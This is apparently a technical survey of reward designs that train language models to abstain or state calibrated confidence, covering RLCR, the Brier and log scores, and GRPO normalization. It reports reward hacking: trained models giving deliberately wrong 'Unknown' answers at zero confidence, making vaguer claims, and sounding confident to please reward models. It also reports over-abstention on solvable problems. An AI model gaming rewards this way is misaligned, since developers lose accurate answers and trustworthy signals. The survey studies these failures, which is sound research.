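|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5 | 11.4 | 0.1 | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 93.3% |
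| 2 | 67% | 85.8 | 6.1 | 8.2 | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9 | 2.8 | 34.4 | 95.8% |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 removed almost half of the errors and lowered the share of right answers by less than one percentage point. Raising it from 5 to 10 lowered the share of right answers by 19 points and the share of errors by only 2.5 points. This second increase is worthwhile only if an error does more than about 7.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

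The same small Qwen3 model was much less accurate on medicine. On multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, it was right half the time with *L* = 0. With *L* = 5, it answered 7% of the questions and was right on 87% of those. With *L* = 10, it declined to answer 99.6% of them. The threshold at *L* = 10 is 91%, which is higher than the accuracy any of the medical models reached on the questions it answered.

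Mohamadi and colleagues also combined such models in a chain. Each MATH problem went first to the model with the highest penalty, then to the next model whenever one declined. A chain of models with penalties of 10, 5, 2 and 1 got 88.5% of problems right and 6.9% wrong, with an average of 1.53 queries per problem. The model trained with *L* = 0 also got 88.5% right on its own, but it got 11.4% wrong. Adding that model to the end of the chain raised the share of right answers to 90.0% and the share of wrong answers to 10.0%.

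### A penalty for each false claim

A biography contains many claims, usually some true and some false. Piché, Milios and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can learn self-restraint through iterative self-reflection*, therefore gave 1 for each true claim, −*L* for each false one and 0 for abstaining. They chose a target accuracy ρ and set *L* = ρ/(1 − ρ). An answer then scores higher than abstaining only if the share of its claims that are true is above ρ, and adding a claim raises the expected score only if that claim's probability of being true is above ρ.

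Training used no answer key. The model wrote 16 answers to a request, split them into claims, and rated from 0 to 100 how well each claim agreed with sentences from its other answers. It then wrote new answers from a prompt containing the claims it had rated above the target, and repeated this process for up to three rounds. The researchers added an "I don't know" answer with a reward of 0 and trained the model on the scored answers. A larger model with access to Wikipedia checked the claims, but only to evaluate the results.

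Before reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model made 13.5 claims per biography request, of which 45% were true. After reinforcement learning with a target of 50%, it declined half of the requests and averaged 7.3 claims per request, of which 91% were true. The published averages imply that true claims rose slightly, from about 6.2 to 6.8 per request, while false claims fell from about 7.3 to 0.6. Mistral 7B, which was less accurate to begin with, declined 71% of requests after the same training. Its false claims fell from about 9.2 to 0.4 per request, but its true claims also fell, from about 4.1 to 2.9.

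Like other rewards that count claims, this one gives a vague claim as much credit as a precise one, and the trained models wrote less detailed answers. When asked about invented historical events, the Llama models trained with reinforcement learning or DPO seldom abstained. Piché and colleagues suspect that these models had over-optimized the reward by making vaguer claims when unsure.

### Letting the user set the target

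A developer who trains one model per penalty must choose the penalties in advance. With the open rubrics of Kalai and colleagues, a user could instead state a target confidence *t* in the prompt, and the penalty for an error would be *t*/(1 − *t*). A target of 75%, for example, gives a penalty of 3. Substituting *t*/(1 − *t*) for *L* gives a confidence threshold of *t*.

Kalai and colleagues found that stating a harsh penalty isn't enough to make a model act on it. Mohamadi and colleagues later got a similar result when they told 11 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would lose up to 100 points for an error. None of the models declined to answer any of 1,273 medical questions. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was the only test on which several models responded to the penalty, with GPT-4o's abstention rate rising from 4.9% to 20.8%.

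Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, therefore used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the rubric, a method they call explicit risk thresholding. For each mathematical problem, they drew a threshold *t* at random between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt and applied the matching penalty. The model became more cautious overall, but it declined about as often at low thresholds as at high ones. It declined too many problems even at *t* = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty. Wu and colleagues attributed this to the noise of training on many different thresholds at once. They then averaged the reward over all thresholds instead, which produces a scoring rule for stated confidence.

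### How GRPO cancels the penalty

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Suppose a group of eight samples contains two abstentions and six wrong answers. At *t* = 0.5, each wrong answer receives a reward of −1, so the mean reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. At *t* = 0.9, each wrong answer receives −9, and the mean and standard deviation are both multiplied by nine, so the division cancels the increase in the penalty.

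| Target *t* | Rewards | Advantages with division | Advantages without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 and −1 | +1.73 and −0.58 | +0.75 and −0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0 and −9 | +1.73 and −0.58 | +6.75 and −2.25 |

The division removes the ninefold difference. In general, if a fraction *f* of the group gets the higher of two rewards, the advantages are

$$A_{\text{high}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}, \qquad A_{\text{low}} = -\sqrt{\frac{f}{1-f}}$$

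These formulas don't contain the rewards, so they don't depend on *t*. The rewards cancel in the same way when a group has only correct and wrong answers. As before, groups with identical rewards give no signal.

The target *t* still has some effect only in a group that contains correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. In the birthday group, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the advantage of abstaining from 0.71 to 1.21 and lowers the advantage of the correct date from 2.12 to 1.44. But He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

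The formula may also explain why the model of Wu and colleagues declined to answer so often at low targets. In a group of wrong answers and abstentions, a penalty of 0.01 pushes the model towards abstaining as strongly as a penalty of 99. The training signal was almost the same at every target above zero, so training did little to make the model behave differently at different targets.

Dropping the division exposes a second problem, because the penalty grows without limit as *t* approaches 1. It is 9 at *t* = 0.9, 99 at *t* = 0.99 and 999 at *t* = 0.999, so a few groups with very high targets can dominate an update and make training unstable.

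### A model that responds to the target

The remedy, called RLEC, subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It also multiplies all the rewards by (1 − *t*)<sup>*b*</sup>:

$$R = \begin{cases} (1-t)^b & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{if the model abstains} \\ -t(1-t)^{b-1} & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

If the answer has probability *p* of being correct, its expected reward is (1 − *t*)<sup>*b*−1</sup>(*p* − *t*). This is positive exactly when *p* is above *t*, so *b* changes the size of the rewards but not the threshold. Setting *b* = 0 gives the original rewards. With *b* = 1, a correct answer earns 1 − *t* and a wrong answer receives a penalty of *t*, which can't exceed 1.

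With *b* = 0 the model learned to distinguish the targets fairly early, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply, whereas with *b* = 1 training was stable but the model barely distinguished the targets. He and colleagues therefore raised *b* steadily from 0 to 1, so that the differences between targets were large early in training and the updates were gentler later.

They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 questions. Half were math problems, and half came with paragraphs, some of which lacked the information needed to answer. Targets ranged from 0 to 0.9. Across eight benchmarks, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49% and its accuracy on answered questions from about 68% to 81%. Changing the target had little effect on models trained with TruthRL's reward or with explicit risk thresholding.

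The training barely reduced the models' ability to answer correctly. At a target of 0, where the model should always answer, the smaller model got 57.4% of all questions right, compared with 58.2% after training with a binary reward. The larger model got 64.1% right, compared with 64.0%.

When the researchers restored the division by the standard deviation, the model stopped distinguishing the targets, which strongly supports their diagnosis. Doubling the group size to 16 without removing the division didn't help. But the division can't be the only obstacle. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model with the penalty stated in the prompt, using a variant of GRPO that omits the division. As the stated penalty rose from 0 to 10, abstention on MATH rose by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. Training with a constant penalty of 3.6,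 the average of the penalties they used, worked slightly better than varying it. Their run lasted 150 steps, compared with almost 600 for RLEC (five passes over 30,000 questions), so shorter training may explain part of the difference.

RLEC also doesn't guarantee that a model will reach its target accuracy. An accuracy of 81% is 9 points short of a 90% target, and the shortfall was much larger on questions that test factual recall. On SimpleQA-Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, accuracy on answered questions fell below the target by an average of 38 points for the smaller model and 37 for the larger one. Both would have scored better by declining every question. He and colleagues point out that small models lack much of the knowledge these questions require. That explains the low accuracy, but a model that could detect these gaps would decline almost every question. Neither half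 of the training data required the model to recall facts without help, so it may have had too little training in judging which facts it can recall.

### Questions the model could have answered

Any penalty for wrong answers makes a model decline some questions it would have answered correctly. With *L* = 9, for example, it should decline a question that it has an 85% chance of getting right. These lost answers count as over-abstention, even though declining maximizes the expected reward. Over-abstention shows that a model has learned the reward badly only when its chance of being right is above the threshold.

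Supervised training can cause far worse over-abstention than a penalty does. Wei and colleagues compared their method with R-Tuning, which trains a model to answer "I don't know" to training questions it appears unable to answer. They applied it to questions on which all 256 sampled answers were wrong. After R-Tuning on CRAG, the Llama model declined 91.3% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and got 2.4% right, compared with 83.0% for the original model. After training on CRAG with the penalty, it declined 2.7% and got 84.6% right.

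Mohamadi and colleagues checked whether their models declined the right questions. They took the MATH problems that each model declined in at least half of its attempts and measured how often the model trained with *L* = 0 answered them correctly. The *L* = 1 model declined 154 problems this often, and the *L* = 0 model was right on these 33.6% of the time, compared with 88.5% on all problems. The *L* = 10 model declined 878, on which the *L* = 0 model was right 75.2% of the time. Both figures are below the respective thresholds of 50% and 91%, so the abstentions were justified on average, although the model could solve many of the problems it declined at *L* = 10.

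An average can hide mistakes on individual questions. The researchers give five extreme examples from the logic puzzles. On three of them, the *L* = 0 model was right at least 98% of the time, yet the *L* = 10 model declined to answer in 69–78% of its attempts. Those abstentions were mistakes because the *L* = 0 model's accuracy was above the 91% threshold for answering. On the other two, the *L* = 0 model was right 86–88% of the time, which is below the threshold, so the *L* = 10 model was correct to decline every time.

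Some abstentions reflect how long the model works on a puzzle before giving up. In 59% of the 44 abstentions the researchers examined, the model gave a reason such as "This is taking too long". When they asked the *L* = 1 model the same puzzle again, up to 64 times, until it gave an answer, its right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5% and its abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%. About four in five of the additional answers were right, so the model could solve many of the puzzles it had abstained on when given more attempts.

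With *L* = 20, the puzzle model declined every puzzle. The model trained with *L* = 10 would have done better under the same penalty, averaging 0.56 points per puzzle compared with 0 for always abstaining. The *L* = 20 model probably got stuck because a group made up only of abstentions has no effect on training, so a model that has stopped answering gets no signal to start again. The *L* = 10 model nearly got stuck too, abstaining on 97% of easy puzzles around step 80, but that rate fell to 10% by step 300.

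## Rewards for stated confidence

A penalty for errors teaches a model to compare its chance of being right with a single threshold. If the model instead writes its confidence next to each answer, readers can apply their own thresholds. Someone checking an elevator's load limit can ignore answers below 99% confidence, and someone playing a quiz can accept 40%. The reward has to make the model both try to answer correctly and state its true chance of being right. Since any single answer is either right or wrong, this chance is how often the model is right across the answers it can't tell apart.

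### Scores that make honesty pay

Suppose an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states a confidence of *q*. An obvious penalty is the gap between *q* and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its expected value is

$$p(1-q) + (1-p)q = p + (1-2p)q$$

The expected penalty is linear in *q*, so it is always lowest at one end of the range. A model that is 70% sure should therefore claim 100%, which gives an expected penalty of 0.30, compared with 0.42 for stating 70%.

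The Brier score squares the gap, and its expected value is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The choice of *q* doesn't affect the last term, and the other term is smallest when *q* = *p*. For the model that is 70% sure, the expected penalty is now 0.21 for reporting 70% and still 0.30 for reporting 100%. A scoring rule is proper if the honest probability has the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other probability has a worse one.

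The log score is also strictly proper. It is log *q* for a right answer and log(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. With natural logarithms, the slope of its expected value is *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is zero only at *q* = *p*. The two scores differ mainly in how much they penalize confident errors. The Brier penalty can't exceed 1, but the log penalty has no limit. The log penalty for a wrong answer is 4.6 at 99% confidence and 6.9 at 99.9%.

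### The log score as information

In bits, the log penalty is −log<sub>2</sub> of the probability that the model gave to what turned out to be true. Its expected value splits into two parts:

$$H(p) + \left[p\log_2\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right]$$

*H*(*p*) is the entropy of the outcome, and the bracket (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the extra expected penalty for misstating confidence. It is zero when *q* = *p* and positive otherwise, so an honest model's expected penalty is the entropy. A model that is 50% sure has an expected penalty of 1 bit if it states 50% and 1.74 bits if it states 90%.

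The score also measures how much the stated confidence reveals about whether an answer is right. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly overall, and it accurately states 90% confidence on half of them and 30% on the other half. For a reader who knows only the overall rate, the uncertainty about whether an answer is right has an entropy of 0.97 bits. For a reader who also sees the stated confidence, the entropy is 0.47 bits on half the answers and 0.88 on the rest, an average of 0.68. The information gain is the difference, about 0.3 bits per answer. It equals the improvement in the expected log score over stating 60% every time, which would be calibrated but add no information beyond the overall rate.

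These bits measure information about whether the answer is right, not about what the asker wanted to know. If a model answers "banana" when asked for someone's birthday and states a confidence of 0%, both scores are perfect because no uncertainty remains about whether the answer is right.

Rewarding Doubt, a 2025 method, trains a model with the log score alone and keeps the penalty finite by clipping the confidence so that it never reaches 0 or 1. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) warn that rewarding calibration alone can lead a model to give deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence. When they took a model they had trained for accuracy and trained it further with the Brier score as the only reward, its accuracy fell to zero and it wrote empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0.

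Rewarding Doubt had earlier shown that a developer can protect accuracy by applying the reward only to the text about confidence, not to the answer. When Damani and colleagues tried this with the Brier score, accuracy stayed at 62.0% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. The ECE was 0.08, but the AUROC was only 0.53, so the confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

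### Adding a reward for being right

Damani and colleagues' own method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), adds 1 for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier score:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1-(1-q)^2 & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ -q^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

The expected reward is

$$p - \left[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\right] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

An honest model's expected reward is therefore *p*². Overstating or understating its confidence lowers the expected reward, and choosing an answer more likely to be right raises it. In the birthday example, a model with 30% confidence in the exact day has an expected reward of 0.09 if it states 30% and −0.40 if it states 100%.

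"I don't know" with a confidence of 0% earns 0, so even a poor guess earns more on average if the model states its confidence accurately. RLCR lets the model keep guessing and relies on the reader to discard low-confidence guesses. It also gives little incentive to improve on hard questions, because raising the chance of being right from 10% to 20% adds 0.10 to the expected binary reward but only 0.03 to the expected RLCR reward.

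The reward also does not depend on how informative an answer is. If the grader accepted both the month and the exact day as correct, the expected reward for the model that is 70% sure of the month would be 0.49 for giving the month and 0.09 for giving the day.

### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, using GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. They removed one of the two necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked information it needed to answer. The table compares the trained model with the original model, a model trained on a binary reward, and the binary-reward model with confidence supplied by a separate classifier. The last three columns are averages over six benchmarks not used in training, including SimpleQA and GSM8K.

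| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Unfamiliar accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Binary reward and classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The model trained with the binary reward gave almost every answer a confidence of 90–100%, whether it was right or wrong.

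RLCR's calibration was much worse on unfamiliar tasks, where its ECE was 0.21. That is less than half the ECE with the binary reward, but it is still high. On these tasks, the model's confidences in different sampled answers to the same question often added up to more than 100%, although only one answer could be right. On HotpotQA the totals stayed close to 100%.

Even on HotpotQA, RLCR's stated confidence left the correctness of most answers in doubt. Its Brier score was 0.21, compared with about 0.24 for stating 62% confidence in every answer. The low ECE shows only that the stated percentages were accurate on average.

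Asking models to analyze their uncertainty before stating their confidence helped, but the reward mattered more. The model trained on the binary reward still had an ECE of 0.34 on HotpotQA when its prompt asked for the analysis. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis, and its outputs were less than half as long as with the analysis. The researchers also trained a model that received 0.5 for abstaining. When they told it to answer everything and state its confidence, its ECE was 0.31. Under that reward, a model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%, so it has no incentive to distinguish a 60% chance from a 90% chance.

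The gains also varied between models. Training on HotpotQA reduced the ECE of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model to 0.09, compared with 0.38 under the binary reward. For Qwen3-8B, the reduction was smaller, from 0.36 to 0.23.

When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, RLCR had an ECE of 0.10 on mathematical benchmarks, compared with 0.26 for the binary reward, and the two were almost equally accurate. They then added a warm-up stage where the model imitated 500 analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1. This improved calibration slightly but lowered accuracy on unfamiliar tasks from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

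### When a deliberate error earns more

If the log score replaces the Brier score in this reward, an honest model's expected reward is *p* − *H*(*p*), where *H*(*p*) is the entropy in nats. The table compares this with other rewards for an honest model.

| Chance of being right (*p*) | Correct only | Correct minus Brier | Correct minus twice Brier | Correct plus log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
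| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

A deliberately wrong answer with near-zero confidence earns about 0 under all four rewards. With the log score, this is more than an honest attempt earns whenever *p* is below about 0.65. The stated confidence is accurate in both cases, so answering wrongly on purpose does not worsen the model's calibration.

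Damani and colleagues demonstrated the problem with an artificial task. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, or it could give an invalid answer with zero confidence. With the log score, it soon gave the invalid answer almost every time, and its accuracy was zero. It made real predictions with the Brier score and got 34.4% right. The log score didn't cause this collapse on HotpotQA, where the model reached an accuracy of 59.5% and an ECE of 0.07, both slightly worse than with the Brier score.

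Whether such a reward is broken depends on what the developer wants. A model that writes "Unknown" with zero confidence has abstained. Subtracting *k* times the Brier score makes abstaining the better choice when *p* is below (*k* − 1)/*k*, the same threshold that a penalty of *L* = *k* − 1 for errors sets. A developer could deliberately choose *k* = 10 to set a threshold of 90%, but one who only wanted better calibration may set a threshold without noticing.

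### The condition for a reward that can't be exploited

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards avoid this problem. Let *f*(*q*) be the reward for a right answer at confidence *q*, and *g*(*q*) the reward for a wrong one. The reward is safe if, for some function *s*(*q*) that is never negative,

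$$f'(q) = (1-q)\,s(q), \qquad g'(q) = -q\,s(q), \qquad f(0) \ge g(0)$$

The two slopes make honesty optimal. As the stated confidence rises, the expected reward changes at the rate

$$p\,f'(q) + (1-p)\,g'(q) = (p-q)\,s(q)$$

This is positive or zero below *p* and negative or zero above it, so no confidence does better than *q* = *p*. If *s* is positive everywhere, every other confidence does worse.

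The condition at zero ensures that the reward favors accuracy. For an honest model, the expected reward rises with *p* at the rate *f*(*p*) − *g*(*p*), the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers at that confidence. This difference never shrinks as confidence rises, because *f* never falls and *g* never rises, so it is enough to check that a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one near zero confidence.

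RLCR only just meets the condition, since right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence. It would fail with any weight above 1 on the Brier score. Adding a log score to correctness fails because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as stated confidence approaches zero. The binary reward meets the condition, but its *s*(*q*) = 0, so stated confidence doesn't affect it.

Tan and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a range of rewards and found the exploit on ordinary datasets. The table gives accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with paragraphs removed and on the easiest math problems in the DeepMath dataset.

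| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Correct minus Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correct minus twice Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correct plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

On HotpotQA, both unsafe rewards caused the largest relative drops in accuracy on the questions the model was least likely to get right, as the theory predicts. A developer could easily miss this because the model still answers many easy questions well. Near the end of training, some outputs were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

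The theory doesn't require the model to refuse every DeepMath problem, as it did. A model trained for accuracy alone got 53.1% of the easy problems right, so it probably had a better than even chance on many of them, which made them worth attempting even under the reward with twice the Brier score. Once all its sampled answers were refusals, the model may have got stuck like the puzzle model that declined everything under a penalty of 20.

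The log score is usable if the stated confidence is clipped, which makes the penalty finite, and the score's weight is low enough to meet the condition. In these experiments, the lowest confidence the model could state was about 0.5%, and Tan and colleagues gave the log score a weight of about 0.19. At that weight, a right answer earned slightly more than a wrong one even at the lowest confidence. Accuracy stayed close to its level under the binary reward on all four datasets.

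### Leaning towards over- or underconfidence

Safe rewards can still differ in which mistakes they punish most. The Brier score charges the same for overstating a probability by 0.2 as for understating it by 0.2. Tan and colleagues also tested a reward that they call the Brier-log hybrid:

$$f(q) = q, \qquad g(q) = q + \ln(1-q)$$

If the chance of being right is 70%, claiming 90% lowers the expected reward under the hybrid by 0.13, while claiming 50% lowers it by only 0.05. A model that can't estimate its chances precisely should therefore err towards understating its confidence. Other rewards favour overstating it, and at the extreme they approach the binary reward.

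The trained models mostly followed this order. Tan and colleagues measured the difference between accuracy and average confidence for three small models from the Qwen and Gemma families. Rewards that lean towards overconfidence tended to produce more overconfident models than rewards that lean towards underconfidence. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many answers had an invalid format.

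A developer could use this to offset a known bias, but meeting the condition doesn't ensure that training goes well. The hybrid is safe in theory, yet accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems fell to 33.1%, compared with 53.1% under the binary reward. This may be because the hybrid rewards improvement on hard problems even less than RLCR does. A model that has a 40% chance of being right, and states that confidence, earns an average reward of 0.16 under RLCR and 0.09 under the hybrid.

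### Averaging over every threshold

Wu and colleagues derived the same reward as RLCR in a different way. After their attempt to train a model on thresholds stated in the prompt failed, they had the model write a confidence *q* and imagined a reader who accepts the answer if *q* is at least some threshold *t*. They then averaged the resulting score over every possible *t*.

For each threshold they used rewards of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2*t* − 1 for abstaining. An answer is then worth giving only when *p* is above *t*, exactly as with a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*), but no reward exceeds 1 in size. If all thresholds are equally likely, the average reward for a right answer is

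$$\int_0^q 1\,dt + \int_q^1 (2t-1)\,dt = q + (q-q^2) = 2q-q^2$$

For a wrong answer, the first term becomes −*q* and the total is −*q*². Since the total for a right answer, 2*q* − *q*², equals 1 − (1 − *q*)², the totals match the RLCR reward in both cases. The Brier score can therefore be read as the average result when many readers, each with a different tolerance for error, act on the stated confidence.

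The resulting reward depends on how much weight each threshold gets. Averaging the original rewards of 1, 0 and −*t*/(1 − *t*) gives the Brier-log hybrid, because the huge penalties at thresholds near 1 add up to a logarithm. Tan and colleagues prove that any non-negative weighting of thresholds gives a safe reward, provided the average is finite. They also prove the converse, that every safe reward is such an average plus a constant for right answers and an equal or smaller constant for wrong ones. Choosing a safe reward therefore largely means choosing which readers to give the most weight.

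Wu and colleagues used this reward to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 17,000 mathematical problems. They tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems, and on SimpleQA, whose questions are unrelated to the training data. They also tried taking the confidence from the critic, the second model that Proximal Policy Optimization trains to predict the score. The calibration error in the table is a smoothed version of ECE.

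| Model | BeyondAIME accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | SimpleQA accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 29.1% | 0.72 | 0.63 | 6.2% | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-4B, averaged reward | 39.5% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 5.8% | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-4B, critic's confidence | 38.7% | 0.88 | 0.06 | 3.1% | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 0.70 | 0.43 | 54.5% | 0.56 | 0.45 |
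| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.71 | 0.16 | 43.8% | 0.84 | 0.10 |

On mathematics, the small model became better than GPT-5 at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, although it solved far fewer problems. Averaged over all thresholds, its ratio of right to wrong answers was about 2.2 times the ratio when it answered everything, compared with about 1.2 times for GPT-5. Training with a binary reward gave an accuracy of 36.1% and a calibration error of 0.56, so the improvement in calibration came from the new reward. Accuracy under the two rewards differed by only about three problems out of 100.

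The results on SimpleQA are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The trained model's calibration error was 0.46, which is close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.45 but worse than Grok 4's 0.31, though the summary describes it as on par with both. Since the model's accuracy was about 6%, an error of 0.46 also implies that its average stated confidence was roughly 50%.

Some skill did carry over, since the AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70. Training on mathematics seems to have taught the model something about which of its factual answers are more likely to be right, but not how rarely it is right about obscure facts. The critic shows the same pattern more strongly. It had the lowest calibration error of any model on BeyondAIME and one of the highest on SimpleQA.

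Wu and colleagues also tried a clipped log score, weighted so that right and wrong answers both earn 0 at the lowest confidence. On BeyondAIME, the log score improved the ratio of right to wrong answers more than the Brier version did, because it penalizes confident errors more heavily. But it had a lower AUROC, at 0.85, and somewhat lower accuracy, at 36.4%.

### Confidence in the reasoning as well as the answer

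A model can reach a right answer through faulty reasoning, and RLCR then rewards it for being confident. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, ask the model for two numbers, its confidence in the answer (*q*) and its confidence in the reasoning (*r*). They subtract an extra penalty from the RLCR reward:

$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} \lambda_1 (q-r)^2 & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ \lambda_2\, r^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

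After a right answer, the model loses reward if the two confidences differ. After a wrong answer, it loses reward for its confidence in its reasoning. The method doesn't check the reasoning itself, so *r* is only the model's own estimate, and the only evidence of whether that estimate was justified comes from the answer key.

Lee and Lee trained three models on mathematics. The table gives averages over mathematical benchmarks and over unfamiliar ones that test other kinds of reasoning and factual recall.

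| Model and reward | Mathematics, accuracy | ECE | Unfamiliar, accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, binary | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, binary | 66.6% | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B, RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.17 |
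| Llama-8B, binary | 59.5% | 0.35 | 40.5% | 0.53 |
| Llama-8B, RLCR | 52.1% | 0.29 | 42.1% | 0.28 |
| Llama-8B, RL-ARC | 56.7% | 0.25 | 43.3% | 0.19 |

RL-ARC had a lower expected calibration error than RLCR in every comparison and higher accuracy, though sometimes only slightly. The Llama model (a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs) was still less accurate on mathematics than with the binary reward, by almost three percentage points under RL-ARC and more than seven under RLCR.

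Lee and Lee attribute the gain to the attention to reasoning, but part of it may come from the extra penalty, which makes it optimal to state a confidence below the true chance of being right. With both weights set to 1, the best confidence in the answer is *p*/(1 + *p*(1 − *p*)), so a model that is 50% sure should state 40% for the answer and 20% for the reasoning. The reward is therefore not a proper scoring rule, although with equal weights a deliberate error still earns less than an honest attempt.

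If a model tends to be overconfident, pushing it to state lower confidence will reduce its ECE even if it has learned nothing about its reasoning. This fits the results on unfamiliar tasks, where overconfidence is usually worst and RL-ARC's advantage in ECE was largest for two of the three models. But lowering the confidence of every answer wouldn't change the AUROC, which rose from 0.76 to 0.83 on mathematics for Qwen3-8B. At least for that model, the method also improved how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Comparing RL-ARC with a safe reward that leans towards underconfidence would show how much the second number contributes.

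### Reward models that prefer confident wording

All these rewards need an answer key or a reliable checker. For open-ended requests, developers often use a reward model instead, a model trained on human preferences to score answers. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that such models give higher scores to answers with higher stated confidence, whatever the quality of the answer.

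One experiment used RewardBench, a collection of paired answers in which one is better than the other. Two copies of the same answer differed only in their stated confidence, which was 7 to 10 out of 10 in one copy and 0 to 3 in the other. The models tested clearly preferred the high-confidence copy, whether the answer was good or bad. When the worse answer in a pair had high confidence and the better one had low confidence, the models chose the worse answer much more often than before.

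Training against a reward model with this bias teaches a model to sound sure. Leng and colleagues compared models before and after training on preferences and found that the trained versions gave mostly high confidences, while the earlier versions gave a wider range. This source of overconfidence is separate from binary grading, which merely ignores stated confidence.

They proposed two remedies. PPO-M retrains the reward model to give higher scores when better answers state high confidence and worse answers state low confidence. PPO-C leaves the reward model unchanged. It scores each answer with the stated confidence removed, then compares that score with a running average of recent scores. If the score is at or above the average, high confidence increases the reward and low confidence reduces it. Below the average, the effect is reversed.

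Across six datasets, models trained with either method were generally better calibrated than models given standard training, and similarly accurate. On GSM8K, PPO-M lowered the expected calibration error of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points.

Neither method gives the model a precise incentive to state 60% instead of 80%. In PPO-C, the adjustment is linear in the stated confidence, so for any given answer the reward is highest at one of the extremes, as with the unsquared gap. Both methods also treat a preferred or high-scoring answer as correct. They can counteract a bias towards confident wording, but a proper scoring rule also requires information about whether the answer was right.

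### Confidence as a written number

A model trained with RLCR writes its confidence as text, one token at a time, so the number can vary between samples even when the answer and reasoning are the same. If a model should state 70% but writes 60% half the time and 80% the other half, its average is right, but its expected Brier penalty is 0.01 higher than if it always wrote 70%. In general, the extra penalty from this variation equals the variance of the stated confidence.

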